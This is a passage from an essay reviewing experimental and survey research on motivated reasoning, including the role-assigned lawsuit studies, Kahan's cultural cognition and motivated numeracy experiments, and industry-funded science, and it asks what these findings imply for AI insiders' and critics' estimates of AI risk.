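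Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each judged five ambiguous accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, though not significantly. The eight-point gap in approvals is small, but these auditors only had to imagine the client, and they had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

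Agents on a flat fee may still have been engaged in motivated reasoning, if they wanted to serve their clients well. But Moore and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't require a motive, which is that the arguments a person makes for a client come to mind more easily later. If so, an AI company's employee could become too optimistic without caring about her shares, because she spends her days writing launch announcements and answering critics. A safety campaigner could become too pessimistic in the same way, from writing about extinction every day.

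Taking a judge's perspective may not prevent bias either. In Engel and Glockner's (2014) *Role Induced Bias in Court*, subjects read the evidence in an assigned role and learned that a judge had already decided the case. They expected to help the judge draft the opinion, so they no longer had a reason to favour their side. Their own verdicts still favoured it, and their view of the evidence shifted to match.

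Students and volunteers may be easy to sway because they have little practice at arguing for positions they don't hold, but being assigned a side also swayed competitive debaters, who do this constantly. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion shortly before the debate. The debaters' answers to factual questions moved towards whatever would help their side, and they became more confident in its position. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study, also reports a shift in their attitudes, measured by their willingness to donate to causes their side favoured.

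The effects were smaller than in the laboratory. They persisted after an hour of debate, in which each side heard the other's best arguments, and after a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers. The debaters knew that they had been assigned their side at random and could easily have argued the other, a reminder that people who argue for the same employer for years don't have.

### Why accuracy pay works in some tasks and not in others

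*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Subjects briefly saw a pattern, such as tilted stripes or coloured dots, and said which kind it was. Some patterns could bring a mild electric shock in the laboratory or a loss of money online, as Neuroscience News explains. Subjects were less likely to identify a pattern correctly when it was linked to a shock or a loss, and tended to see the harmless one instead.

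The bias grew when the patterns were harder to tell apart. Higher pay for accuracy reduced it only where extra mental effort could make the pattern clearer. This helps explain why paying for accuracy did so little in the other experiments. E-Settle's agents had already read all the material, and they could not work out the professors' valuation they were trying to match by concentrating harder. Nor could the debaters find the answer to a factual question by thinking harder about it during a competition. As with Kunda's accuracy goals, trying harder helps only people who have a better method to use.

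Engelmann and colleagues built the task around anxiety, and their result is the closest experimental counterpart to Akerlof and Dickens's frightened worker. But it doesn't quite test whether a stake lowers estimates of danger. Everyone would dislike an AI catastrophe, including people with no shares or job in the industry, so if dread makes people misread warnings, it should lower estimates across the whole population. Insiders and outsiders would differ only if insiders had more reason to be anxious, for instance because a real danger would also end their careers or mean that they had helped to cause it.

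### Tests that found no bias

When the patterns signaled a gain of money instead of a loss, the wishful thinking disappeared. Earlier research on pleasant outcomes had also given mixed results. These findings fit poorly with the simplest version of the hypothesis, that people judge AI safe because they hope to get rich from it.

In *Belief updating*, Barron (2020) tested directly whether people favour good news about money as they seem to favour good news about themselves, and found no such asymmetry. On average, people's beliefs moved about as far as they should under Bayes' rule, so w was close to 1 for both welcome and unwelcome evidence. Individuals differed a great deal in how they updated, but Barron found no evidence of a sizeable subgroup that responded more to one kind of news than to the other, so the average does not seem to hide optimists and pessimists who cancelled each other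 out.

Barron's task differed from the others in at least two ways that could explain the null result. First, each piece of evidence had a known likelihood ratio, which an experimenter needs to compare people's judgments with Bayes' rule. People have little room to argue away evidence whose strength is that well defined, whereas nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a witness statement in a motorcycle case. Second, the news concerned money, which may matter less to people than their intelligence or the thought of an electric shock. Barron's result alone can't show which difference was responsible, or whether both were.

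Gneezy's advisers did bend their beliefs for money, so a financial gain is sometimes enough to bias people. It probably worked here because the belief let the advisers do something profitable. An adviser who persuades herself that B is the better investment can collect the commission with a clear conscience, but someone who misreads a pattern as a winning one gains nothing. If that is right, people should be most biased about the dangers of AI when believing the risk is low lets them keep doing something profitable, such as training the next model. A retired investor who owns shares in the same company but makes no decisions there would have much less reason to bend his estimate. None of these experiments compared the two situations directly, so this explanation of why their results differ is a guess.

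The results thus depend mostly on when people learn their interest, how ambiguous the evidence is and whether fear is involved, and little on the size of the payment. People who judge before learning their interest are harder to bias, even with money. Once they have a side in mind, they lean towards it when reading ambiguous evidence, and a bonus for accuracy doesn't reliably prevent this.

### From the laboratory to AI risk

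People estimate the risk from advanced AI under conditions similar to those in which the experimenters found a bias. The evidence is highly ambiguous, and a researcher at an AI company reads most of her employer's safety results after taking the job, as the students read the file after learning their role. Paying her for accuracy would probably not improve her estimate of p(doom), because she can't find the answer by working harder. It might improve her forecasts of next year's capabilities, because she can run tests and look at trends.

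An insider who thought carefully about AI risk and wrote down an estimate before any company approached her is more like the advisers who learned about the commission late. Her original estimate should be fairly free of this bias, and a dated record would make later drift visible. But after she joins, she will already have taken a side when she interprets new evidence.

The sums in these experiments were tiny, while an engineer's shares can be worth more than a house. The accuracy bonus was $1 in the lawsuit and $3 in the E-Settle sale, and the agents on commission gained 50 cents for every million dollars on the price. The E-Settle experiment found no sign that bias grew with the stake over the small range it tested, and a larger stake can also make a person more careful. These studies don't show whether an engineer with $5 million in shares is more biased than a colleague with $50,000.

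Subjects also learned the correct answer quickly. A judge had already ruled and the professors had already valued the company, so subjects knew that a correct figure existed and that the experimenter would check their estimates against it. Estimates of extinction risk get no such check. People seem likely to care less about accuracy when they know their mistakes will never come to light, though none of the experiments tested this.

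Nobody's career was at stake in these experiments, either. The students stopped being plaintiffs when the session ended, and had to get on with their opponents in the next class. An AI researcher may spend ten years among colleagues who share a view and build a reputation on it, which could make the bias much stronger. She also chose her job, and if Kunda is right that dissonance requires free choice, experiments that assign roles leave out part of what would affect her. On the other hand, she knows far more about AI than the students knew about motorcycle accidents, and the experienced debaters were less biased than laboratory subjects. A gap of $21,783 between two predicted awards also can't be converted into the number of percentage points a stock option takes off someone's p(doom).

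The bias in these experiments ran in both directions. Plaintiffs' predictions were too high and defendants' too low, and buyers' agents were roughly as far from the professors' valuation as sellers' agents. Staff at a safety organisation also have a role that could affect how they read the evidence, and the experiments give no reason to expect them to be exempt from this bias.

An experimenter could get closer to the question by randomizing when engineers receive shares in an AI company. All of them would read a safety report and estimate the probability of a serious failure within a year, but half would receive their shares before reading the report and half after giving their estimates. The sums would still be modest and the engineers' careers would not be at stake, but they would be judging AI, and their estimates could be checked against what happened after a year.

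## Experiments on cultural values and risk perception

The students in the motorcycle lawsuit played plaintiffs or defendants for an afternoon. People who argue about the dangers of a technology also bring values they have held for years, which experimenters cannot assign at random. But experimenters can measure those values and then randomly vary what people read. Kahan and his collaborators ran the best-known experiments of this kind to test cultural cognition, where the stake is a person's standing in her group. Several other teams have since repeated or challenged these experiments.

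### Measuring values

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky published the underlying theory in 1982. They held that people notice dangers that support their preferred way of organising society and overlook others, so disagreements about risk are partly about what a good society looks like. For example, someone who admires business has a reason to doubt that factories are poisoning a river, because believing it would justify restricting the factories, while someone who blames business for inequality finds it easy to believe.

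Kahan measures these values on two scales, described in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale concerns whether rank, sex, age or family should determine who gets which goods, offices and duties. One of its items is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism–communitarianism scale concerns whether people should fend for themselves or depend on one another, and includes the item "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives."

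Subjects rate how strongly they agree with each item on four or six points. A short version has six items per scale, three favouring each end. Suppose a woman answers 5, 6 and 5 out of 6 to the individualist items and 2, 1 and 2 to the communitarian ones. Reversing the second set gives 5, 6 and 5, so her total is 32 out of 36, which makes her a strong individualist. Her totals on the two scales place her on a two-dimensional map. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, at opposite corners, tend to disagree most about technological and environmental risks.

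Older questionnaires by Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, had a separate scale for each worldview. Answers to items on the same scale were often inconsistent, and a person could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, so that the theory made no definite prediction about what they would fear. Kahan's scales avoid this contradiction, and American samples answer them fairly consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of that consistency with a maximum of 1, is 0.76 and 0.84 for the two short scales. The scales work less well in other countries.

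The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a more basic objection to this research. Writing about the older questionnaires, he estimated that worldviews explained only about 5–10% of the variation in how people perceived risks. Explaining 5% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the population is split evenly between individualists and communitarians, and half of all people call a technology dangerous, that correlation means about 39% of individualists and 61% of communitarians call it dangerous. A gap of that size would matter to a politician, but someone guessing one expert's p(doom) from her values would still be wrong most of the time.

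According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group at Yale, the two scales explain more of the variation than party or left–right ideology does. *The associations of cultural worldviews, political orientation, and trust with COVID-19 risk* (Cheng, Taber and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from two American panels during the pandemic. More individualistic people thought COVID-19 less severe and worried about it less, and once the researchers controlled for worldviews, political orientation no longer made a significant difference.

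Some of the items are close to opinions about policy. A person who agrees that "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money" has already expressed a view that applies to regulating AI. If she then calls the risk from AI small, the researcher may have measured nearly the same opinion twice. Surveys also can't show whether the values or the beliefs about risk came first, so most of the argument depends on the experiments.

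### Balanced information about an unfamiliar technology

In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) studied how people react to an unfamiliar technology. They surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, more than 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 read only a short definition of it. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and one on possible harms, such as damage to people who breathe in nanoparticles. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks would be greater, on a scale from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

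The information barely changed the average rating of nanotechnology, which was 2.66 without it and 2.65 with it. But hierarchical individualists who read the information gave an average rating of 2.81, compared with 2.65 for those who did not. Egalitarian communitarians who read it gave lower ratings than those who did not, averaging 2.57 compared with 2.73. Without the information, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists, and with it they were clearly less favourable.

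The differences are small. A change of 0.16 is about a twentieth of the length of the scale. The groups were small too, since the 350 informed subjects averaged fewer than 90 for each of the four cultural types. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even then, the divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians was significant only at the 10% level. Hierarchical communitarians, whose two values should have opposite effects according to the theory, shifted as far toward a negative view as egalitarian communitarians did. The experiment is decent evidence that the same two paragraphs can move people's views in different directions, but weak evidence of how far they move.

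A less famous result from the same survey may matter more for comparing AI insiders with outsiders. Among people given only a definition of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who weren't. Knowledge doesn't seem to explain this gap. The familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease, the internet and gay marriage, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain. Individualists were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology in the first place. When unfamiliar subjects were given more information, their average rating didn't rise.

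This is the selection effect again, though here it looks like an effect of expertise, and it could produce the same pattern in a survey of people who know a lot about AI. But reading two paragraphs teaches someone far less than years of work inside a laboratory, so the nanotechnology result can't rule out that insiders learn something reassuring.

Another experiment varied which application of nanotechnology the text emphasised. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that emphasising consumer goods made individualists see more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians see more risk, while emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. They had hoped that a message about businesses making money from cleaning up the environment would appeal to everyone, but it did not. Presenting nanotechnology as protection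 against another alarming danger, such as arsenic in groundwater, made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier.

### Who counts as an expert

Most people can't evaluate a technical argument about nanoparticles or neural networks, so they rely on experts and have to decide who counts as one. Kahan and Rejeski describe an experiment in which subjects read arguments about nanotechnology attributed to fictional policy experts. Subjects tended to adopt the view of whichever expert seemed to share their values, whatever that view was. When both sides included experts who seemed to share their values, the views of subjects with different values converged.

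In a 2011 study by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, about 1,500 Americans read about a fictional scientist with a distinguished academic record and said whether he was a trustworthy expert. The researchers varied only whether an excerpt from his book called a risk high or low. When the risk was climate change, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians differed by more than 50 percentage points on whether he was an expert, and which group trusted him more depended on the excerpt. People who sincerely say they follow the experts can therefore end up with opposite beliefs, because each group counts different people as experts.

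This result can also arise without bias. Suppose Anna and Ben are honest readers who both think there is a 70% chance that a scientist with these credentials is competent. Both assume that a competent scientist gets such questions right 80% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. Anna is 90% sure that the risk is high, and Ben is 90% sure that it is low. The scientist then says that it is low.

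For Anna, a competent scientist would say this with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and an incompetent one with probability 0.5. Her estimate that he is competent falls from 70% to

0.7 × 0.26 / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

For Ben, a competent scientist would say it with probability 0.74, so his estimate rises to about 78%. If the scientist had called the risk high, Anna's and Ben's figures would have been reversed. Neither reader wants any particular answer. Both treat a surprising claim as some evidence that the speaker is unreliable, as people do when a stranger tells them the moon landing was staged. The gap between Anna and Ben is 23 points, much smaller than the gap in the experiment, but it would grow if they were surer of their beliefs or gave the scientist's credentials less weight.

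In 2019 James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate change, pointing out that people who want only to be accurate, but disagree about which sources are credible, will reject the same evidence that motivated reasoners would. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a related objection in 2020. When experimenters randomly vary whether a report suits a person's politics, they usually also vary whether it agrees with what that person already believes. The randomisation shows that the report had an effect, but not whether the political fit or the agreement with prior beliefs caused it. The motorcycle lawsuit experiment avoided this problem by assigning people to sides at random.

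Honest updating of this kind doesn't guarantee that people reach the truth. Anna can dismiss a long series of competent scientists if each one contradicts her, and an observer could hardly tell her from a zealot. Her prior may have come from earlier motivated reasoning, or from friends who share her values. But the remedies differ, because Anna would listen to a scientist whose record she had reason to trust, whereas someone protecting their place in a group would find a reason to reject that scientist too.

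### Whether more skill brings more division

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition predicts that teaching people more science won't bring their views of risk together, because able people are better at finding reasons for what their group believes. In a survey of some 1,500 Americans that he and his colleagues published in 2012, people who knew more science and were better with numbers rated the risks of climate change very slightly lower on average. But among egalitarian communitarians, these people were a little more concerned than the rest of their group, while among hierarchical individualists they were less concerned. The two groups therefore disagreed most at the highest levels of knowledge and skill.

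A survey can't show that skill caused the division, because people who know a lot of science may also follow politics more closely and know better what their side thinks. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults in spring 2013, published in a journal in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They measured subjects' numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed them a small table of results. For some subjects, the table showed whether a skin cream cured rashes. For others, it showed whether cities that banned carrying concealed handguns had more or less crime. Both tables used the same numbers, and swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer.

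The task is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example with these counts:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In these invented figures, crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with gun control, or 75%, and in 107 of the 128 cities without it, or 84%, so the cities with gun control did better. Gun control looks harmful if you compare only the raw counts, since 223 is far more than the 75 cities with gun control where crime didn't rise, and also more than 107. In Kahan's experiment, 59% of subjects chose the wrong answer.

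With the skin cream data, highly numerate people did much better, and politics made no difference. With the gun ban data, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a subject's politics. Highly numerate conservative Republicans were 21 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed a decrease. Liberal Democrats showed the reverse pattern. As a result, the gap in accuracy between subjects whose politics fitted the data and those whose politics didn't was 25 points at low numeracy and 45 points at high numeracy.

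Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that people use their ability to check an answer only when they dislike it. A conservative who glances at the table above and concludes that gun control increases crime has no reason to look again. A liberal dislikes that conclusion, so if she has the skill, she calculates the percentages and finds the mistake. When the headings are reversed, the liberal stops early and the conservative does the calculation.

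The original estimate of the extra division among skilled people was imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could have been as low as 4. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one later independent team that reproduced the result, in Australia, six that did not and three with mixed results. The mixed group includes *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues. Preregistering a study means publishing its analysis plan beforehand, so that researchers can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they like.

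Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters argued that some replications had failed because they used small convenience samples that didn't represent the American public. To address this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original authors that their sampling method was good enough, then recruited 2,355 people from a panel representing the US population. They also preregistered their plan. They reused the numbers from the original experiment's table and applied them to five topics that divide the parties: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Everyone saw a table on a political topic, whereas about half of Kahan's 1,111 subjects had seen one about skin cream.

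More numerate people read the table more accurately whether or not the answer suited their politics. The estimated effect of numeracy on the political gap in accuracy was close to zero. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. When the answer suited their politics, less numerate subjects were about 19 points more accurate and more numerate subjects were 2 points more accurate, but this difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Only the result on taxation resembled the original finding, and it wasn't significant either.

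Political identity did matter, however. Averaged over all five topics, subjects were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side. The researchers had also asked subjects what they believed about the topic, so they could test whether honest priors explained this effect. Subjects were about 6 points more accurate when the answer matched their existing beliefs, but allowing for those beliefs reduced the effect of identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. This counts against the claim that priors explain the whole effect, but doesn't refute it, because a few survey answers measure beliefs imperfectly, and whatever they miss can still show up as an effect of identity. Tappin and Rand, who had raised the objection about priors, co-authored this test.

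Studies in other places and on other topics gave similar results on numerical skill but more mixed results on identity. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 people in Western Europe on immigration. They too found that people reason in line with their values, but did not find that the most numerate were further apart. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables on masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans differed too little on any topic to show political bias, although several of these topics divided the parties at the time.

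Liberals and conservatives seem to be about equally prone to the bias. A 2022 study by Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues re-examined, reported "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", the idea that conservatives are more biased. Stagnaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between the two sides in the effect of numeracy. These experiments don't justify assuming that only AI optimists, or only AI pessimists, fool themselves.

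The idea that clever people are the most partisan therefore rests on one experiment with a wide margin of error and a survey that can't show causation. There is better evidence that identity has some effect, perhaps nine points in a task where many people get the arithmetic wrong. A doubter of AI risk can't dismiss an able opponent's reasoning by claiming that ability only makes people better at deceiving themselves. But every table in these studies had a correct answer that anyone could find by dividing one number by another. Skill may correct people less on questions such as p(doom), where no such calculation exists.

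### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem is real because of what solving it would require. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. In one of their experiments, Americans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and a policy to address it. When the policy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers were the same under both policies.

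Campbell and Kay also tested a problem with a solution liberals would dislike. When looser gun laws were proposed as the remedy for violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control played down how often break-ins happened. So the effect doesn't seem limited to one party.

People who doubt a climate warning more when the proposed remedy is a tax may want to avoid the tax, which has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. But an honest reader might also treat the remedy as evidence about how far to trust the speaker. Someone who suspects that environmentalists exaggerate can reasonably trust a warning less when it comes with a policy environmentalists favour. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two explanations.

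Kahan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. All the subjects evaluated the same scientific information about climate change, but some first learned that geoengineering, meaning large-scale technical intervention in the climate, might supplement cuts in emissions. Those subjects were less divided along cultural lines than the others about whether the science was valid. They were also, if anything, slightly more worried about climate change, although critics of geoengineering often fear that the prospect of a technical fix will make people complacent.

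If solution aversion works for AI as it does for climate change, the official who had staked her career on a national AI programme should find the danger more believable when the proposed response is outside testing of finished models than when it is a moratorium. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving AI engineers the same safety report with one of the two remedies attached and asking them to estimate the risk. If the estimates differed depending on the remedy, they would partly reflect the engineers' views on policy.

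### Judges, lawyers and the public

In 2016 Kahan and colleagues tested whether professional training protects people from cultural bias. They asked 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and about 800 members of the public to interpret ambiguous statutes in cases whose politically charged but legally irrelevant details varied at random.

Members of the public reached verdicts that suited their cultural values, but the judges and lawyers did not. Judges with opposite values converged on the same readings of the law. Law students were nearly as biased as the public, so the choice of a legal career alone is less likely to explain the result, though years of practice might still weed out people who can't set their politics aside.

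On climate change, the legalisation of marijuana and other contested issues, the judges' values divided them much as they divided everyone else. Their training seems to have limited the influence of their values only on the kind of question it prepared them for. Lawyers learn shared conventions for reading a statute and practise them for decades, and colleagues and appeal courts will notice if they ignore them. The judges had no similar training or scrutiny on climate change.

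It is a single study in which the researchers wrote the statutes and the judges knew they were taking part in research. The auditors in the earlier experiment, also trained professionals, did lean towards their imagined client, but unlike the judges, they had been given a client to please.

AI researchers face both kinds of question that the judges did. Reading a benchmark result is like interpreting a statute. Colleagues share the methods and can rerun the test, so an optimist and a pessimist should usually agree on the result. Estimating p(doom) is more like a judge forming an opinion about the climate, and the study gives no reason to think that a researcher's training stops her values from influencing her estimate.

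## Risk judgments by professionals with an interest in the hazard

Many professionals judge hazards on which their salaries, grants or reputations depend, whereas the judges in Kahan's experiment gained nothing from reading a statute one way or the other. Researchers have compared these professionals' judgments with those of colleagues who have less at stake. Selection effects and inside knowledge could again explain any gap, because these professionals chose their jobs and know the hazard well.

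### Reviews of passive smoking and trials of new drugs

The widest gap concerns passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined whether the conclusions of 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 were associated with the reviews' quality or their authors' affiliations. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, topic, year and peer review, only the authors' ties still predicted the conclusion.

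Reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to find passive smoking harmless (94% versus 13%). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that they were 88 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds were 29 to 2 for reviews by authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94 before adjustment.

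A sevenfold difference is still very large, but it is weak evidence of what the authors believed. Tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the harm and paid them to write, so selection could account for much of the difference. Other authors may have written what the sponsor wanted without believing it. Inside knowledge is the least plausible explanation, since later research confirmed that passive smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease.

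The gap is much smaller in drug trials, where a protocol limits what a sponsor can claim. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Company-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The estimate for harmful side effects was too imprecise to show a difference.

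Sloppy methods don't explain this. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), the journal version of the review, reports that company studies and others did not differ in how they allocated patients or followed them up, and that company studies were more often properly blinded. But checking methods doesn't show whether the company tested its drug against a weak rival or at a dose that suited it, or which drugs it chose to test. A firm has good reason to pay for a large trial of a drug with promising early results, and a favourable result may then be honest.

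One comparison bears more directly on the authors' judgment. In six of the papers, conclusions matched results less often in company studies than in independent ones, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Picking a promising drug would make the results look good, but it wouldn't make authors describe those results inaccurately. The mismatch may have come from motivated reasoning or from a marketing department editing the conclusions.

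### Toxicologists and the cancer question

In a confidential survey, professionals can give their judgments without a sponsor editing them. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed American toxicologists and members of the public about the dangers of chemicals. A shorter version of the article, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic and also titled *Intuitive Toxicology*, describes the sample as 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The study focused mainly on the difference between experts and the public, but it also found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than those in universities and government did.

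The gap was clearest on the statement that if a study shows that a chemical causes cancer in animals, "we can be reasonably sure" that it will cause cancer in humans. Only 22% of the industry toxicologists agreed. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada in 1993, where 150 of the 490 members of the national society replied (*Intuitive Toxicology II*), and in Britain, where 312 of 857 replied (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). Both surveys also asked about the more general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

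| Share agreeing | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Britain) | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Canada) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Animal reactions predict human ones (Britain) | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

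Industry toxicologists did not distrust animal tests in general, and in Britain they trusted them more than university toxicologists did. Their confidence dropped when a test found cancer, by 22 points in Britain and 26 in Canada. University toxicologists' confidence rose by 2 points in Britain and fell by 13 in Canada. Neil and colleagues describe the same reversal in the United States. Industry toxicologists resemble the biased reader with a w below 1, who accepts a method until it produces an unwelcome result.

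Industry toxicologists' 22-point drop in confidence could have causes other than self-interest. Cancer studies give animals very large doses, and 85.5% of all the British toxicologists surveyed agreed that effects which occur only at high doses make these studies overestimate the risk to people. A toxicologist who believes that can consistently trust animal tests for most purposes and discount them for cancer. Industry toxicologists also had more experience of testing products, so they may know the weaknesses of cancer tests better. Confidence also fell by 15 points among British government toxicologists, who had no product to sell, so only about 7 of the 22 points are specific to industry.

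The British answers also suggest selection. University toxicologists were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to rate workplace chemicals and prescription drugs as a moderate or high risk, and the gap was similar for suntanning and alcoholic drinks. A chemical company's employees have no obvious financial reason to think suntanning is safe. It seems more likely that people who worry less about hazards in general end up in industry, much as the Americans who already knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease.

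The proportion of women also differed between employers, and women rated most hazards higher than men did. Women made up 38.1% of the British university respondents and 22.9% of those in industry. Women were also at least 10 points more likely than men to accept that cancer in animals meant cancer in humans. If the difference between men and women was actually 20 points, the mix of men and women would explain about 3 points of the 9.6-point gap between universities and industry.

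The samples were also small. Roughly 116 British respondents worked in industry and 82 in universities, so the 9.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. In Canada, only about 20 worked in industry. Either gap could be due to chance, although it would be a coincidence for chance to produce gaps in the same direction in three countries.

The surveys do show how much room the evidence left for a motive to influence judgments. Slovic and colleagues gave the British toxicologists a table of tumour results from four studies of one chemical, covering a few hundred rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence was in each. Only eight people agreed with an official American panel on all four. The specialists disagreed this much even though they all had the same tumour counts.

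### Engineers in an oil province

In a 2012 study, Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer examined how engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, viewed a hazard on which much of their work depends. They analysed answers from 1,077 members of the provincial professional association. A majority in the association's original poll said climate change was real, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Survey shows Alberta engineers want more action on climate change* (2008).

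Lefsrud and Meyer sorted the written answers into five positions. The largest group, 36%, strongly believed that climate change was happening and wanted Canada to comply with the Kyoto Protocol (*A fascinating survey on climate change*, 2016). Another 24% thought natural cycles overwhelmed anything people did. About 17% were fatalists who saw little point in acting, 10% worried mainly about economic damage from regulation, and 5% wanted more regulation but were less sure of the science. The two groups most opposed to regulation contained more senior managers and more people from oil and gas.

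Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but the other explanations are strong here. An engineer who thinks burning oil is ruining the climate has a reason to avoid the oil industry or leave before reaching senior management. Geologists learn early in their training that the climate changed enormously long before humans existed, which may make a natural explanation seem more plausible to them, whoever employs them. The survey had no comparison group of engineers from a province without oil, and people with strong opinions were probably more willing to reply.

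Some respondents also treated their profession as a stake. The University of Alberta's *Survey reveals fault lines in climate change debate* (2013) describes engineers who cited their own education as proof of expertise on climate and denied the credibility of colleagues who disagreed, although they all belonged to the same association and had similar qualifications. This resembles Kahan's experiment with the fictional scientist, except that the engineers were also judging their own expertise.

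### Two estimates of the same laboratory accident

Surveys rarely record the calculations behind people's opinions, but in a dispute about influenza research both sides published theirs. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Critics feared that a laboratory worker might catch such a virus and start a pandemic.

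The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk in 2014, in an article calling for a moratorium. They multiplied two probabilities:

annual risk per laboratory = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely).

The estimated chance of a laboratory infection came from records of American high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The estimated chance that such an infection would start a pandemic, 5% to 60%, came from models of how flu outbreaks grow. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ten laboratories working for ten years would then have a 1% to 10% chance of starting one.

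Fouchier replied in 2015 that an accident of this kind in his laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. That is an annual probability of about 3 in 100 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 30 million.

Fouchier argued that the average American laboratory was a poor basis for estimating the risk at his own. None of the infections in the American data came from a virus. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and respirators, had vaccines and antiviral drugs available, and would go into isolation after an exposure. He lowered his estimate because each safeguard makes an infection, or its spread, less likely. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures made little allowance for such measures, and they depended on the assumption that a virus which spreads between ferrets would spread between people about as well as a pandemic flu.

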